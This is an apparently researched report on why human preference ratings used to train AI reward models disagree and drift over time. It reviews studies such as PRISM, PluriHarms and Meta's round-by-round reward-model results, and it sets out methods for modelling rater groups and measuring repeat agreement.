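Disagreement caused by unclear instructions is easy to mistake for disagreement over values, because in both cases each rater is consistent but differs from the others. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Asking raters to explain their choices might reveal these different readings, but showing them the same pair again won't.

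### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined disagreements in two datasets of human ratings, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They obtained and released the individual ratings, which the original publishers had combined. They counted a pair of answers as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better, unless every rating was a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater significantly preferred one answer and at least one other significantly preferred the opposite answer.

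The researchers identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
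| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Errors contribute to a minority of these disagreements, and style contributes to many more. This is good evidence against treating every dissenting vote as noise, but weaker evidence that the dissenters hold firm preferences, because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs. A rater who chose the shorter answer may always prefer short answers or may have been in a hurry.

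Ordinary reward models score the two responses in a pair almost as far apart when raters disagree about which is better as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores, combined across raters. Its predicted scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points on pairs where raters agreed and 1.34 points on the most sharply divided pairs. A policy trained on such scores gets almost as much reward for taking one side of a dispute as for giving an answer that nearly everyone prefers.

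### Differences between groups of people

A developer who wants to keep disagreement also has to know who disagrees with whom. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a number from 1 to 100. The researchers encouraged them to raise personal values and controversial subjects, and gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

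The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among people in Africa. Some of this is chance, since rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a good deal. People also chose their own prompts, so a regional difference may partly reflect what people there asked about. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by balancing the types of conversation, and found that people still differed when they opened with the same question, such as whether God exists.

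In another experiment, the researchers let small groups choose one model for everybody, using the group's average ratings. Smaller groups more often chose a model that the wider population liked less. In the US sample, groups of 100 men chose models that the population as a whole liked less than those chosen by representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people chose better for the population on average but worse for non-white people, which a developer who watched only the average would have missed. No model suited everyone, and the most popular one had a 45 per cent chance of being a US rater's first choice in the opening turn, where raters compared up to four answers.

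Newer studies had several people judge the same material. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But these traits explained only 2.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 per cent when the researchers included interactions between traits. Features of the prompts explained 27 per cent. The researchers had chosen prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so much of the variation was bound to be between prompts. Even so, someone's age, sex and politics seem to be poor predictors of how they will rate a particular prompt.

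Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers about gender-related subjects. Men rated the answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did. Agreement within each group was also low. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, as with kappa. A developer who replaced all the women's ratings with one typical woman's view would lose most of the disagreement among women.

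### When a rating may not express a preference

If a rater would have answered differently an hour later, there may be no preference to keep. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on six decades of survey research to argue that developers should check whether raters have a preference before deciding how to combine their ratings. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

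They distinguished four kinds of response and used them to classify 44 cases from PRISM in which a person rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once.

| Kind of response | Example from PRISM | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference but has to answer | A standard reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude, or give less weight |
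| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask the question better and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the rater is confused or inattentive | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference, perhaps not fully formed | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it and keep disagreement |

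The 57 per cent share of non-attitudes covers only cases the researchers selected because the ratings differed by at least 15 points. The average difference was 35, so the share does not apply to PRISM ratings as a whole. The researchers also classified the cases by their own reading. They counted all 18 exchanges of greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, largely because they believed nobody could have a real preference about such content.

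Some of the changes may have occurred because PRISM raters saw up to four opening answers side by side, and the same greeting could have looked better or worse next to different alternatives. A rater may also use the slider differently from one day to the next and still rank two answers in the same order. A preference label records only the order, so unstable slider ratings don't show that the labels would be equally unstable.

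The researchers also checked whether wording affected ratings in PluriHarms, using three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. In 16.7 per cent of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version. However, three pairs are very few, and the rates varied widely, from 5 per cent for a question about executives' education to 24 per cent for the reactor requests.

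### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. If these figures are right, many safety labels depend on a data-cleaning decision that few people would examine. But the details in their appendix support smaller effects.

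They divided the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew five raters and recorded whether most of them rated a prompt above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the result for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 per cent. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The headline figure of 18.7 per cent seems to add the two together (28 of 150), but a developer who removes inconsistent raters makes only the first change. The 13.2 points are the gap between the halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

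The measure of inconsistency matters even more than the arithmetic. PluriHarms raters never saw the same prompt twice, so the researchers grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and child harm and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected if that rater's scores were grouped at random

Suppose one rater scores every privacy prompt 20 and every child-harm prompt 90. This rater looks perfectly consistent because the variance within each theme is zero. A second rater separates mild requests from severe ones, scoring them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 within each theme. This rater's ratio is about 1, which the researchers interpret as no better than random grouping. But the second rater may have read more carefully, especially since PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe prompts.

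This could also help explain which raters the filter removes. More consistent raters gave higher harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. The researchers conclude that unstable ratings are biased towards leniency. But people who judge each request on its details may vary more within a theme and also find fewer requests harmful. If so, the filter removes their point of view. There is no independent answer key for these prompts to settle which explanation is right.

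There is less evidence that the filter removes particular demographic groups. The researchers tested whether sex, ethnicity, age, politics and other traits predicted inconsistency and found at most small effects. But the test included only 97 raters, so it could have missed a modest effect on a small group.

Another risk is that dropping every item on which raters waver removes many of the contested cases, where the policy may most need guidance. The repeated ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues classed as constructed preferences mostly concerned subjective or value-laden questions and creative tasks. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether excluding such responses, or giving them less weight, improves a reward model.

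Giving a rater some of the same pairs twice is a much better test of consistency than measuring how much their labels vary within a theme, and it lets a developer drop individual labels while keeping the rater. Before removing any raters, it is worth comparing the average verdicts, topics and backgrounds of the raters who would be removed with those of the raters who would stay.

### Predicting a range of judgements

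Suppose that the careless labels are gone and raters still split seven to three in favour of A over B. A soft label records the split as 70 per cent for A. From that number alone, we can't tell whether every rater leans slightly towards A or seven strongly prefer A while three strongly prefer B.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict two numbers for each answer: an average score, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, for how much people's scores spread around it. If scores follow a normal distribution, the difference between two answers also does, with

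average = μ(A) − μ(B)

variance = σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two scores. It allows for the fact that a rater who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other. The researchers treated a difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They then trained the model to match the shares of raters who gave each judgement:

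loss = −Σ (observed share of a judgement) × ln(predicted share of that judgement)

If A leads by 0.5 on average, the predicted shares depend heavily on the standard deviation of the difference.

| Judgement | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 2% | 31% |
| A slightly better | 48% | 19% |
| Tie | 48% | 19% |
| B slightly better | 2% | 15% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 16% |

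On ratings from real people in MultiPref, this model picked the preferred answer 66.4 per cent of the time, about the same as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model at 66.3 per cent. It was better at finding divisive pairs. Given one pair that raters disagreed on and one they agreed on, it ranked the first as more divisive about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the Bradley–Terry model, which was slightly worse than guessing. A reward model that predicted the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 65 per cent on HelpSteer2. These models can flag pairs for a closer look, but they are too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding which disagreements are real.

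The strength ratings probably helped. An earlier version of the method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues in 2023, ignores ties and treats slight and significant preferences alike. In the same tests, it picked the preferred answer only 53 per cent of the time on MultiPref and 57 per cent on HelpSteer2.

To train this kind of model, a developer needs several ratings for at least some pairs, preferably with the strength of each preference, but doesn't need to know who gave them. The developer still has to decide what the policy should do when the predicted spread is large. The policy could follow the higher average, avoid answers that some people strongly dislike, or ask the user what they want.

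Automatic benchmarks may penalise that last choice. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model score responses to ambiguous prompts, responses that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. A developer could wrongly conclude from such scores that handling disagreement had made the model worse.

### Modelling groups and individual raters

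A predicted spread says that people disagree but not which people. A mixture model assumes that there are several groups of raters, each with its own scores. If η(u) is group u's share of the raters, then

P(A over B) = Σ η(u) × P_u(A over B)

where P_u is the Bradley–Terry probability for group u. The developer need not know who belongs to which group. Expectation–maximisation, the procedure behind the Dawid–Skene method, can estimate the groups by alternating between two steps. One fits a reward model to each group. The other recalculates how likely each rater is to belong to each group:

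probability of group u ∝ η(u) × (the product of P_u for every choice the rater made)

Suppose 70 per cent of raters belong to a group that picks the shorter answer 40 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent to a group that picks it 80 per cent of the time. If a new rater picks the shorter answer once, the chance that they belong to the smaller group is 46 per cent. If they pick it five times in a row, the chance is 93 per cent. The method therefore requires several labels from each rater and a record of who gave each one. The developer also has to choose the number of groups, and a resulting group may have no obvious meaning.

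Alternatively, the reward model can take the rater as an additional input:

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected, given this rater)

The input might be a code that the model learns for each rater, a questionnaire, or a few of the rater's earlier choices. Li and colleagues found that personalised methods predicted individual people's harm ratings significantly better, though with considerable room for improvement. This evidence is useful because it comes from people, whereas earlier work on personalised and group-based reward models, according to Zhang and colleagues, relied on disagreements that researchers simulated using features and frequencies they chose. Simulated groups can be perfectly stable and clearly separated, whereas the groups Ali and colleagues studied were neither.

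Personalisation needs many labels per person or informative profiles, plus a rule for users the developer knows nothing about. It also assumes that each person has stable preferences. A good personal model may be enough if the product gives each user a different answer, but if one policy has to serve everyone, the developer still has to decide how to combine the predicted scores.

### Choosing one answer for everyone

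*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates deciding how a model should respond to disagreement from deciding whose judgements define success. A model could present the range of reasonable views, adopt the view that a user asks for, or give each answer about as often as people in some population would. Each option requires choosing a population, and the result may change if that population is a country rather than a subgroup within it.

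The choice is hardest when the policy can give only one answer. Suppose 70 per cent of raters want detail, 30 per cent want brevity, and both groups' scores are on a common scale from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Detail group (70%) | Brevity group (30%) | Average | Worst-off group's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 9 | 2 | **6.9** | 2 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | **6** |
| Short | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 2 |

The long answer has the highest average score, 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled labels would also score it highest, since raters would prefer it to the medium answer in about 67 per cent of the labels. The medium answer ranks first when answers are compared by the worst-off group's score.

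Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned that second rule into a training method. They learn several reward models by expectation–maximisation and then choose the policy π that maximises

the smallest value, over groups u, of [average s_u(answer from π) − β × KL]

where s_u is the score from group u's reward model. They also proved that the reward model learned from pooled labels must differ from a group's own by at least

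ε × (1 − η(u)) / (4D)

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and D is a limit on the size of the features from which the model calculates scores. In a population split 70 to 30, this minimum is 2.3 times as large for the smaller group. They describe the consequence for the policy as an impossibility result, but it is less surprising than that sounds. If two groups want different answers, no single policy can be the best one for both, and max-min training can't change that. It only decides who gives up how much.

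In a demonstration with film reviews, most simulated raters wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. A policy trained with a single reward model wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness.

The rule protects small groups, but the total loss to everyone else can be very large. In the example above, the average favours the long answer when the detail group is larger than 57 per cent. The max-min rule would still choose the medium answer if the detail group were 99 per cent. Each person in that group would lose 3 points so that each person in the remaining 1 per cent could gain 4. A tiny group of careless or malicious raters could have the same influence. The developer therefore has to decide which groups count and how small a group can be.

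A less visible problem is that Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to all of the brevity group's scores doesn't change its predicted choices, but the scores become 7 for the long answer, 11 for the medium and 14 for the short. The lowest group scores for the three answers are then 7, 6 and 2, so the max-min rule now selects the long answer. The ranking by average does not change, because every answer's average rises by the same 1.5 points. To use the max-min rule sensibly, a developer needs to measure each group's scores from a common starting point, such as its score for the starting policy's answer. The developer also needs some reason, beyond the preference labels themselves, to believe that a point means as much to one group as to another.

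Max-min training also has practical drawbacks. *MPO* (2025) describes it as unstable, because it balances competing objectives, and computationally demanding, because it needs several reward models as well as reinforcement learning. The paper proposes a way to combine policies that takes less compute.

A jury makes it more explicit whose judgements count. The developer trains a model to predict each rater's judgement, draws a panel of simulated raters with a chosen make-up, and combines their predicted scores. Gordon and colleagues proposed such juries in 2022, and Ali and colleagues cite this work as evidence that modelling individual raters recovers minority views that majority voting loses.

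With seven jurors from the detail group and three from the brevity group, the average score again selects the long answer. The median does too, however much the three brevity jurors dislike that answer. With five jurors from each group, the averages are 5.5 for the long answer, 6 for the medium and 5.5 for the short, so the medium answer wins. The method needs the same data as a personalised reward model, and enough raters of each kind to make the simulated jurors believable. The developer has to choose the voting rule and how many jurors each group gets, and can at least publish both choices.

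Few experiments with human ratings show what these choices do to a finished policy. Ali and colleagues used their ratings to fine-tune seven models with DPO, and keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than training on the majority vote did. In Meta's comparison of reward models, by contrast, keeping every rating made little difference. Some of the extra reduction in toxicity that Ali and colleagues found may come from having more training examples, since they had 5,475 toxicity ratings for only 1,761 prompt–answer pairs. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a policy treats dissenters more fairly, especially when men and women disagree about what is toxic. Testing that would require people from each group to judge the finished policies.

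## Measuring whether judgements stay the same between rounds

The methods described so far, from majority votes to juries, use each rating as given. Pooling labels from several rounds also assumes that a rater who preferred answer A in March would still prefer it in June. A developer can check this only by showing raters some of the same pairs again.

### Repeat agreement

Repeat agreement is how often the same rater gives the same judgement on seeing the same pair again. Suppose a rater has a usual answer for each pair and gives it with probability p every time. The formula for agreement between two equally accurate raters then also applies to two judgements by this one:

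repeat agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If a rater labels the same pairs twice and gives their usual answer 80 per cent of the time, their two labels will match on about 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of pairs. A rater who guesses would reach about 50 per cent. The first rater's labels differ on about a third of the pairs even though their preferences never changed, because each label has a one in five chance of not matching their preference.

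The formula also works in reverse:

p = (1 + √(2 × repeat agreement − 1)) / 2

The result is a little too high when some pairs are harder than others. If a rater gives their usual answer 95 per cent of the time on half the pairs and 65 per cent on the other half, the average is 80 per cent. But repeat agreement is 72.5 per cent, from which the formula gives an estimate of 84 per cent.

Now suppose that between two rounds a rater's usual answer reverses on a share d of the pairs. If a is the repeat agreement within each round, then

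agreement between rounds = (1 − d) × a + d × (1 − a)

If a is 68 per cent and judgements reverse on a tenth of the pairs, agreement between rounds is 64.4 per cent, less than 4 points below a. Without repeating pairs within each round, a developer couldn't tell this drop from ordinary inconsistency. The table shows what three combinations would suggest if all pairs were equally hard.

| Repeats within March | Repeats within June | March against June | Likely reading |
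|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 75% | No sign of change |
| 75% | 65% | 69% | Same preferences, less consistent judging in June |
| 75% | 75% | 65% | Usual answers have reversed on about a fifth of pairs |

In the last row, repeat agreement within each round is the same in June as in March. Raters who have all switched from liking long answers to liking short ones can still be perfectly consistent within each month.

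Small changes take many repeats to detect. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real fall, the number needed in each round is about

7.85 × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₁ − a₂)²

where a₁ and a₂ are the two agreement rates. A fall from 75 to 70 per cent takes about 1,250 repeats in each round, a fall to 65 per cent about 330, and a fall to 73 per cent about 7,500. The calculation treats every repeat as independent. If ten raters supply all 1,250, one who has stopped paying attention affects 125 of them, so it is better to spread the repeats over many raters.

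### What to build into each round

The checks have to be in place before the first round, because nobody can go back later and collect March's repeats. A workable procedure has five parts:

1. Show each rater some of their pairs twice within the round. Put many other pairs in between, swap the left and right answers, and give the second copy a new identifier so that nothing marks it as a repeat.
2. Keep a fixed set of pairs that raters judge again in every round, with the same prompts, answers, screen layout and instructions.
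3. Mix the repeats, the fixed pairs and the new pairs in random order. If the fixed pairs always come last, tiredness will look like a change in standards.
4. Carry some raters over from each round to the next, and have both the returning raters and the newcomers judge the fixed pairs.
5. Hold back some labels from every round to test reward models on. For Llama 2, Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch.

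The fixed set should include close pairs as well as clear ones, because almost everyone will keep choosing the better answer in a clear pair even if their standards change. Answers from the first policy will look dated by the sixth round, so the developer should add some of each round's pairs to the set while labellers keep judging the older ones. The fixed pairs should stay out of the training data, where they would be counted several times and could no longer serve as a test. In a round of 25,000 labels, 1,250 hidden repeats take up 5 per cent of the labelling budget.

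Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used hidden repeats in a study of the phrase "rather than" in research papers. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate, in two batches on different days. In each batch, the software showed each researcher 40 early items again later, under new identifiers. One researcher gave the repeated items the same label 76 per cent of the time, and the other did so 84 per cent of the time. The two agreed on 73.6 per cent of items. Agreement on which uses were annoying was much lower between the two researchers than between either researcher's first and repeat labels, so some of their disagreement came from lasting differences in taste.

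These repeats did not rule out a change between batches. The second rater called a larger share of uses annoying in the second batch than in the first. The first rater's few complaints about papers from 2019 all came in the second batch, and this rater reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase over time. The batches contained different sentences, so part of this could be chance. Judging some of the same sentences in both batches would have helped show whether the raters' judgements had changed. The study is also a limited guide to preference labels, because it had only two raters, both authors, who judged single sentences rather than pairs of answers.

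Its random order did make the comparison between old and new papers more reliable than either rate by itself, because a rater who grows harsher during a mixed batch marks both kinds down about equally. A developer who wants to know whether June's policy is better than March's can have the same raters judge answers from both in one shuffled queue.

### Telling rater drift from distribution shift

Suppose raters agreed with each other on 72 per cent of pairs in March and only 62 per cent in June. The answers had changed by June, and the raters may have changed too, so either or both could explain the drop. Raters compared the same answers in both months only on the fixed pairs.

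| | March pairs | June pairs |
|---|---|---|
| March raters | 72% | not available |
| June raters | 70% | 62% |

June's raters agree 2 points less often than March's did on the same March pairs. Those 2 points of the fall come from the raters or their working conditions. The other 8 points come from the material, because they are the difference between two sets of pairs that the same raters judged in the same month. If June's raters had also agreed on only 62 per cent of the March pairs, the whole fall would have come from the raters or their working conditions.

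Raters' preferences can shift in the same direction without changing how often they agree with each other, so the developer should also compare their choices between rounds. If raters picked the longer answer in 60 per cent of the fixed pairs in March and 50 per cent in June, their preference for longer answers has probably changed.

Raters who worked in both rounds show where such a change came from. If they choose as they did in March and the newcomers choose differently, the change came from the new mix of raters. If the returning raters also choose differently than before, something has affected them, such as practice, tiredness or months of reading better answers. The two cases need different remedies, described later in this report.

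Even when the pairs are fixed, the other answers a rater sees change between rounds. An answer that seemed good in March may seem poor in June because the rest of the queue is now better. A related effect is that the share of a category in a sample can affect how readily people apply it, which is partly why Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some older papers in their second batch. To measure how much the other answers matter, a developer could give some June raters the March pairs in a separate session, without June's answers.

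A fixed set also tests consistency only on the kinds of material it contains. If June's users have started asking for legal advice and the March pairs contain none, June's raters could judge every old pair as before and still judge the legal advice by a standard that March's raters would have rejected.

### Changes within one session

Raters' judgements can change over an hour as well as over a month. Image classification makes this easier to measure because every image has a correct label. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) reanalysed a dataset in which 2,571 crowdworkers had each sorted 200 small images into ten categories, with ten attention checks mixed in. Average accuracy was 94.9 per cent, but 18 people's accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between their first 100 images and their last 100.

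One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. Another dropped to about 15 per cent correct for a short stretch and then recovered completely. Other people stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images did not cause these falls. This is the same reasoning as with fixed pairs.

Eighteen people are only 0.7 per cent of the workers, and in a group this large a few such falls would happen by chance. The more useful finding for a developer may be that nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks, which means that a handful of easy questions can miss a long lapse.

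Judgements can change more during a session of skilled work. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. Preference labels have no answer key for measuring accuracy in this way, but a developer can compare repeat agreement early and late in a session if it stores the time and position of every label. If March's raters worked for half an hour at a time and June's for three hours, the developer could mistake the effects of tiredness for a change between rounds.

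### Kidney allocation choices over two weeks

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger test of whether people repeat their choices. They asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each description gave eight facts about the patient, including child dependents, years on the waiting list, expected years of life gained, past violent crimes and drinking before diagnosis.

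Participants could take part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each within two weeks. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the positions of the patients shuffled. The results cover only the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. People who complete three sessions are probably more conscientious than those who don't, so the full group may well have been less consistent.

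On average, participants departed from their usual choice (the patient they had picked more often) between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. If everyone were equally consistent, two answers from the same person to the same comparison would match 89 per cent of the time at the lower rate and 68 per cent at the higher. Defining the usual choice this way makes the least consistent people look more consistent than they are. Someone who saw a comparison six times and guessed each time would, on average, appear to depart from a usual choice 34 per cent of the time rather than 50.

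The researchers designed the six comparisons to differ in difficulty. In one of the two easiest, one patient stood to gain five more years of life but was worse off on all seven other facts. In the two with the most trade-offs, four facts favoured each patient. People were clearly more consistent on the two easiest comparisons than on the other four.

Difficulty also varied from person to person. Keswani and colleagues used each participant's other choices to estimate Bradley–Terry scores for the patients, and treated a comparison as harder when the two patients' scores were closer. People were less consistent on comparisons that were hard by their own scores. They were also less consistent if they relied on more of the facts and, to a lesser extent, if they took longer to answer.

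The researchers conclude from these patterns that the wavering is more than random noise. The difficulty pattern doesn't show this, because a person whose preferences never changed would also be less consistent on harder comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person picks the higher-scoring option 88 per cent of the time when the scores differ by 2, and 62 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.5. If asked twice, they would make the same choice 79 per cent of the time on the first comparison and 53 per cent on the second.

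Another of the study's tests gives better evidence of real change. The researchers fitted a simple model to each participant's 60 choices in each session. They then compared pairs of models from the same person's different sessions, measuring how often both models made the same prediction on 10,000 random comparisons, after allowing for chance. Agreement was lower for sessions further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Noise would reduce agreement equally however far apart the sessions were, so some people's preferences, or their ways of choosing, do seem to have changed within days.

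### What unstable choices do to a trained model

Keswani and colleagues then sorted people by whether they repeated their choices and by whether the models fitted to their successive sessions agreed. They split the group at the median on each measure. Of the 404 people, 147 were in the stable half on both measures, 153 were in the unstable half on both, and 104 were in the stable half on one and the unstable half on the other.

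Over the sessions, the stable people tended to rely more on the one fact that mattered most to them. The unstable people kept using many facts and changing how much weight they gave each one. The evidence that their weights kept changing is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers measured the change as a running total, which can only go up.

The researchers trained a separate Bradley–Terry model on each person's choices and tested it on held-out choices. These models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. A GPT-2 language model trained on half of everybody's pooled choices had a gap of 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual models in every group.

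Much of a gap like this is unavoidable. If a person gives their usual answer 80 per cent of the time, even a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 20 per cent of the time. For someone who gives it 94 per cent of the time, the figure is 6 per cent. A higher error rate therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the wrong preferences.

An error rate that grows with time is more worrying. The researchers trained models on a single session and measured their errors on later ones. For the unstable group, errors rose significantly when the training data came from the first, third or fourth session, while the rise for the second narrowly missed significance. A separate regression found small rises for the stable group as well, for models trained on any of the first three sessions. Either changing preferences or growing carelessness would produce such a rise, so a developer who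 sees one should also check repeat agreement within each session.

Even with this much data, the researchers could not say why an individual had changed. A person who comes to rely on one fact may be tired, or may have worked out what they care about. Asking people which facts matter to them doesn't fully solve the problem. Among those who finished all five sessions, the most consistent participants gave importance scores that matched their choices least well. They named more facts as important than their choices reflected.

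The study may be a poor guide to how large the problem is in preference labelling. It used moral choices that most people never face, described by eight short facts. Raters judging longer answers have more to notice or overlook each time, which could make repeat agreement lower than in the study. A developer's rounds may also be months apart.

### A three-day retest of preferences between AI answers

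*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reported a retest with real AI answers. People compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used stored personal information about them and the other did not. Only the person could judge whether they liked this use of their information, so a second rater's judgement could not replace a second judgement from the same person.

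Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of their comparisons again, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

By the formula above, 68 per cent means that a rater gives their usual answer about 80 per cent of the time. Some of the 24 changes may have been moves to the scale's "about the same" option rather than reversals.

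The sample is very small. If the 75 comparisons are treated as independent, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 57 and 78 per cent, and the real uncertainty is greater because only ten people took part. Two rounds with 75 repeats each could reliably detect only a fall of about 20 points or more. The difference between strong and slight preferences is as expected, but a gap of this size would occur by chance about one time in six if strength made no difference. The retest also included no same-day repeats, so it can't separate people who changed their minds over three days from people who would have answered differently within the hour.

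The researchers nevertheless built and tested their reward model only on the stronger preferences, which left 291 pairs out of 821 usable judgements. The model predicted 72.8 per cent of these choices, close to the 73.9 per cent repeat agreement for strong preferences. Repeat agreement, like agreement between raters, does not limit how accurate a model can be, because a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would match about 85 per cent of such labels.

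Two results near 68 per cent are too little evidence to set a standard rate. One comes from kidney choices at their least consistent, and the other from ten people's judgements of AI answers. The repeated PRISM ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues classified can't be used to set a standard rate either, because the researchers selected cases in which the rating had changed. Developers will have to measure the rate for their own raters and tasks.

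### Meta's reward models, round by round

Many developers have no repeated pairs but have labels from every round. They can train a reward model on the labels up to a given date and test it on earlier and later rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's social chat models, reports this test for four rounds in late 2024. Each reward model in the table was trained on all the labels up to and including its own month. The figures are the percentage of raters' choices it predicted correctly. The raters were judging answers at the end of existing conversations, which Meta calls static data.

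| Labels used for training | September round | October round | November round | December round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September | **72.5** | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| Up to October | 71.5 | **72.1** | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| Up to November | 73.2 | 74.3 | **72.5** | 61.9 |
| Up to December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | **74.2** |

Each model is right 72 to 74 per cent of the time on the newest round it was trained on (in bold), but only 56 to 62 per cent on later rounds. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Most of the drop occurs within about a month. When raters chatted with the characters live and judged each turn, accuracy was lower throughout, at 61 to 67 per cent on the newest training round and 50 to 55 per cent on later ones.

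December's choices followed a pattern that the September model hadn't learned. The model trained on December's labels predicted 74.2 per cent of those choices, which no model could have done if the raters had been choosing almost at random. More noise in the later labels therefore can't explain the drop. Some of this pattern may be peculiar to the round, since labels from one month may share raters, characters and topics even when the test pairs are new.

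The pattern could have changed because the answers changed. Between rounds, Meta deployed new versions of the policy and collected new conversations. It also filtered the pairs for differences in length and emoji use, so easy stylistic clues in one round might not work in the next. The raters could also have changed, through new recruits, new instructions or new expectations. Every column of the table pairs raters and answers from the same month, so either change could have produced these numbers.

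Labels from December's raters on a sample of September's pairs would separate these two explanations. If the September model still predicted about 72 per cent of those labels, the raters would have kept their standards, and the drop on December's round would come from the new material. If it predicted only about 57 per cent, the raters' standards would have changed.

Accuracy on old rounds holds up as labels accumulate, and the December model is slightly better on September's pairs than the September model was. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the instructions for raters consistent, so that later labels did not contradict earlier ones. The result is evidence against a complete reversal of standards on similar material, since conflicting labels should have made predictions for the older rounds less accurate. But a model with 70 billion parameters may be able to detect which round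 a conversation resembles and apply a different standard to each, in which case the labels could conflict without lowering the accuracy shown in the table.

The instructions also changed somewhat. According to another part of the account, the questions put to raters evolved in response to user feedback, new features and observed failures. After one version of the policy filled its answers with emojis, Meta adjusted both the instructions and the mix of data, though it is unclear whether this happened during these four rounds.

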